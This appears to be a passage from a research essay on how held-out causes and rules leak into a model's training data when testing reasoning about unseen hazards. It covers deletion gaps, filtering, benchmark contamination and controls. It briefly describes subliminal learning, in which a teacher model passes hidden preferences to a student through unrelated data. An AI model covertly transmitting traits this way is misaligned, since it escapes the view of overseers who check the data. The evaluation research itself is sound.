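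The comparison with and without an action also requires a hazard that depends on the action in a way a careful reader could suspect. If the hazard strikes only civilisations that have adopted a certain government, and nothing in the records hints at this, the right estimate is the same for every government. The owner could add a harmless early sign, such as small unexplained population losses under that government, and test whether the model raises its estimate when the sign appears.

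Freeciv also comes with a warning that its computer players may not cope with more than minor changes to the rules. This partly helps keep the hazard hidden, because players that aren't programmed to expect it won't reveal it by preparing for it. But the script could disrupt play in other ways, so the owner should first compare games where the hazard exists but never strikes with games where it doesn't exist. If they differ, a model could detect the hazard from the difference without reasoning about unseen causes.

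## How a held-out cause leaks into training

A test on an unseen cause is informative only if the model had no information about that cause. *Leakage* is any route by which information about a held-out cause reaches the model before the test. The route can be obvious, such as a row that someone forgot to remove from the record, or indirect, such as the gap left by a deleted row.

### The gap that deletion leaves

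In the dam world, heavy rain and a jammed gate coincide in 0.5% of years, so 1,000 years should contain about five such years. The probability that they contain none by chance is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007, so the absence of such years is strong evidence that someone deleted them. If a learner gives deletion a prior probability of 1% and chance is the only other explanation, noticing the gap raises that probability to about 60%. The learner might also infer that rain prevents jams, which would make it underestimate the danger.

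Deleting the erosion years leaves a fainter trace, because only about two rows in 1,000 disappear and a learner with no information about erosion wouldn't predict them. But if the rows keep their year numbers, a jump from 411 to 413 marks year 412 as a disaster year.

Language models are often bad at noticing when something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they were poor at detecting missing text, especially when little was missing, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes. A second check confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses these models flagged, but only 6.1% of the omissions.

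An owner should therefore close a gap rather than mark it, though having no gap is better still. In the training world, crews could free the gate before every storm, so that rain and a jam never actually coincide. The test world would then have no crews, and the owner would have to warn the model that the rules may differ, as with filtered records.

### Near misses and scattered traces

A detailed record that omits the years when erosion destroyed the dam may still include years when it almost did, along with repair bills and reports of cloudy water. A model may be able to infer the cause from these even if no entry names it.

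In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an unnamed city. They trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No statement identified the city, but the model could often say that it was Paris, name the country and suggest a typical food. Other models, trained only on single coin flips, could say whether a coin was biased. The models were unreliable on complicated patterns, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

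Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, came closer to holding out a rule. In chess, a player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so most ordinary moves become illegal. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check in new games. These models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training.

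Much of this ability came from related positions, such as those where a careless move would expose the king. Removing the training signal from those positions cut the estimated contribution of the other data by 63%. Removing it from random groups of positions cut the contribution by 33% or 19%.

But another model chose well among legal moves while still giving illegal ones a high probability. It had checks in its input but was never trained on the replies. The legal reply it rated most likely was the move played in 64% of positions, close to the fully trained model's 68%. Yet it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. Someone who measured only accuracy among legal moves could therefore conclude that the rule had leaked almost completely, even though the model's probabilities were still badly wrong.

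Less information leaked in a model of molecules written as text. After training without examples of how to close a ring of atoms, the model gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps on the missing examples raised this probability to 0.36.

### What filtering removes

Some developers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models, a task much like holding out a cause. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to remove 8.42% of pretraining documents, targeting knowledge related to biological weapons. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models lacked that knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. The models could still use the information when a prompt or search tool supplied it, so an owner has to check a model's tools as well as its training data.

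Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of the target material, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The small amount a filter misses can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

One study compared two ways of removing medical knowledge from training data. Removing whole documents left the largest model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual words and word fragments lowered its performance to about that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. One of the methods tested replaced each removed fragment with a special marker, and such markers help a model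 detect a gap.

Removing a rule after a model has learned it is a poor substitute for never training on it. Marosi and Antal tried to remove a rule from chess models by training them to get worse at replying to checks. They then resumed ordinary training, still without any replies to checks. After 12 steps, the models gave legal replies 81% to 91% of the probability shared between legal moves and moves that left the king in danger. Over the same 12 steps, models that had never trained on such replies improved by less than three percentage points.

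In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model whose data had only been filtered. Suppression may be useful against misuse, but it would distort a test of unseen causes, because a model trained to get erosion wrong might give it a lower probability than a model that has never encountered it.

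### Columns, messages and questions

Simulators often contain things that exist only because of the hidden rule. If the dam's record has a seepage column that reads zero for 1,000 years, a model can guess that seepage matters. An unused error message or an entry in a list of disaster types could reveal the same thing. The owner should produce the training records with a version of the simulator that lacks both the rule and every name connected with it.

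The question itself can also reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a question written in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the testers already have the answer can deduce that it is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had a similar flaw. In another dataset, with questions written from news reports, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't.

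Search tools can leak in the same way. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were written before the pandemic, the search engine ranked them after it had begun.

Asking for the probability that internal erosion will destroy the dam reveals that cause to the model. The owner should instead ask for the probability that an unlisted cause will destroy it, and use the same wording in worlds that have no unlisted cause.

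### Components that trained elsewhere

A model may also know the rule from data the owner never controlled. Telling the model to ignore that knowledge doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail in forecasting tests because language models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from after the cutoff.

Training a model from scratch is safer but difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep everything after 1913 out of a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed library stamps from scanned books and built their own vocabulary of word fragments to keep modern words out. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers made from the words of old documents.

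Luo and colleagues then asked the model about 1,168 later events. One version gave correct information about 0.6% of them, or about seven. The rate was low partly because the model's recall of history was poor, and it gave correct information about only 20.3% of earlier events. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so later volumes got into the training data.

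Using a model that knows the rule can be risky, even if it only helps to prepare the data. Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 10,000 examples per dataset. In one setting, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training, but only 12.9% did when the researchers left out the opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples. The effect disappeared when they trained all the network's weights instead of a small add-on.

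The effect may therefore be fragile, but text that the teacher didn't write can also carry the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher only scores existing data, and researchers select the data that agree with it. In these experiments, the teacher passed on preferences and other traits rather than the rules of a world. Still, it is a sensible precaution not to let a model that knows about erosion write or select the dam's records.

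### Published rules and repeated tests

Anything a tester publishes can end up in the training data of later models. Li and colleagues have put their benchmark code and their changes to Freeciv's source code online. Searching the training data for exact copies would not rule out a leak.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, items that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and for every problem in another. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

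Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose by 10 to 11 points. A leak about some hidden rules may therefore also improve a model's answers about other rules from the same designer.

Owners can also leak information through their choices. A network's estimate for an event that never happens in training can drift down as training continues and so may match the right answer at some point by accident. An owner who checks the held-out test every day and stops when the score is best will pick that moment, and the network will seem to have reasoned well. Onoda and colleagues avoided this by choosing their training settings on five games they did not use in the evaluation.

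### The designer's habits

A simulator's author may follow patterns without knowing it. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and each variable equals its cause plus random noise with a variance of 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting by variance gives the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) showed that common methods of generating test data for causal discovery have this flaw, and that algorithms may benefit from it.

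Rescaling the variables helps, but other patterns can remain. Herman (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, describes a repair that removes the pattern in the variances but can create a new pattern in how well the other variables predict each variable. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) finds clues to the causal order in the random graphs, whatever equations the designer uses.

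In the dam worlds, the designer might add a hidden hazard only to the larger worlds, or always give it a rate of 0.002. A simple check is to train a crude classifier on superficial features, such as the number of columns, and see whether it can pick out the worlds with the hidden hazard.

### When a trace is legitimate evidence

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes leakage by its effect, which is that a model achieves a lower loss than it could with legitimate information alone. People disagree about which information is legitimate.

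*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a model, along with everything that leads to it, and then asking the model to derive the result again from basic tools. A success counts only if nothing leaked from the removed material, so researchers cannot mistake a remembered result for a new derivation.

The argument against such strictness is that scientists infer unseen dangers from traces. An engineer who sees cloudy water below a dam and suspects erosion is doing the job well, and the chess models that learned about checks from other threats to the king were arguably doing something similar. If an owner removes every trace, a model has only its prior and the length of the clean record to estimate from, so the test can't reward it for noticing warning signs.

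The owner can settle this by declaring before training which evidence is permitted and calculating the reference answer from that evidence. In the earlier test, for example, half of the worlds contain erosion, and the owner keeps the worlds that were clean by chance. Cloudy water appears at some point in 80% of the worlds with erosion, whether or not erosion strikes, and in 10% of the others.

| Permitted evidence | Reference answer for next year |
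|---|---|
| The clean record only | 0.00024 |
| The clean record and a report of cloudy water | 0.0010 |
| The clean record and a report that the water stayed clear | 0.00006 |

If the test allows reports about the water, a model that answers 0.001 after a report of cloudy water has reasoned correctly. If the test excludes these reports and the model still gives higher probabilities in the worlds with cloudy water, information about the water has leaked.

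The same rule can reveal hidden leaks, because no forecaster limited to the permitted evidence can beat the reference answer on average under a proper score. If a model does so over many worlds, by more than chance would explain, it has used other evidence. This test is harder to apply to language models because nobody can calculate exactly what a model should conclude from the general knowledge in every engineering text on the web. Testing a language model therefore requires a hazard that those texts don't cover.

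### Controls

**Random removal.** The owner trains a second model after removing the same amount of data at random, as Sun and colleagues did in the storm study. If both models get worse by the same amount, the loss of data explains the result. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, removing the training signal from positions with a check delayed learning about checks, but removing it from the same share of random positions didn't. The owner can also test data that only look relevant. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on the items most similar to the test problems, excluding duplicates, barely changed accuracy.

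A simple classifier, called a probe, can test whether a model's internal activations reveal the hidden rule. The same test should be run on an untrained network, because the probe may learn the rule from its own labelled examples. Researchers can also measure how quickly a copy of the model learns the rule. Marosi and Antal compared the real chess rule for replying to a check with a scrambled version in which every move had the wrong label. Models starting from scratch found the two about equally hard to learn. Models that had trained on the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the scrambled version as for the real one, so they had already learned something relevant to the real rule. Learning speed can therefore reveal knowledge that a test score misses. Among models with scores near the minimum, comparing two models' scores was hardly better than chance at predicting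 which would learn the missing skill faster.

A model can't have learned an invented rule from a textbook if the rule has no real counterpart. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places a language model in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, which it has to discover by experiment. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes a world where force equals mass times velocity, so a model that relies on ordinary physics gets the wrong answer. Invented rules are also harder for models to discover. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), only one of twelve models made any discoveries without hints. A model may also reasonably assign a lower probability to a strange hazard than to a familiar one, which is another reason to state how common such hazards are.

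**Decoy worlds** have the same columns, questions and permitted evidence as the test worlds, but the hidden rule never acts in them. A model's average answer should be the same in both groups. If it averages 0.001 in worlds with erosion and 0.0001 in the decoys, it is detecting erosion from something outside the permitted evidence. This check works even if the owner can't calculate a reference answer. It can't detect general knowledge about erosion, because that raises both averages equally, so it works best with an invented rule.

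The US defence research agency DARPA used **sealed mechanisms** in SAIL-ON, a programme on how AI systems cope with unexpected changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes to Monopoly, and a generator that the organisers kept secret. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results in trials run by an independent evaluator. Each trial had 100 games, and a change appeared in one game and stayed for the rest. The team's system detected 32% to 90% of changes, depending on their type and difficulty.

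The organisers also occasionally released small sets of changes they had already used, which helped teams improve but may have taught them the designers' style. To reduce that risk, an owner could have several people write hazards independently and retire each one after use. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed rules before the test would let others check that nobody had altered them.
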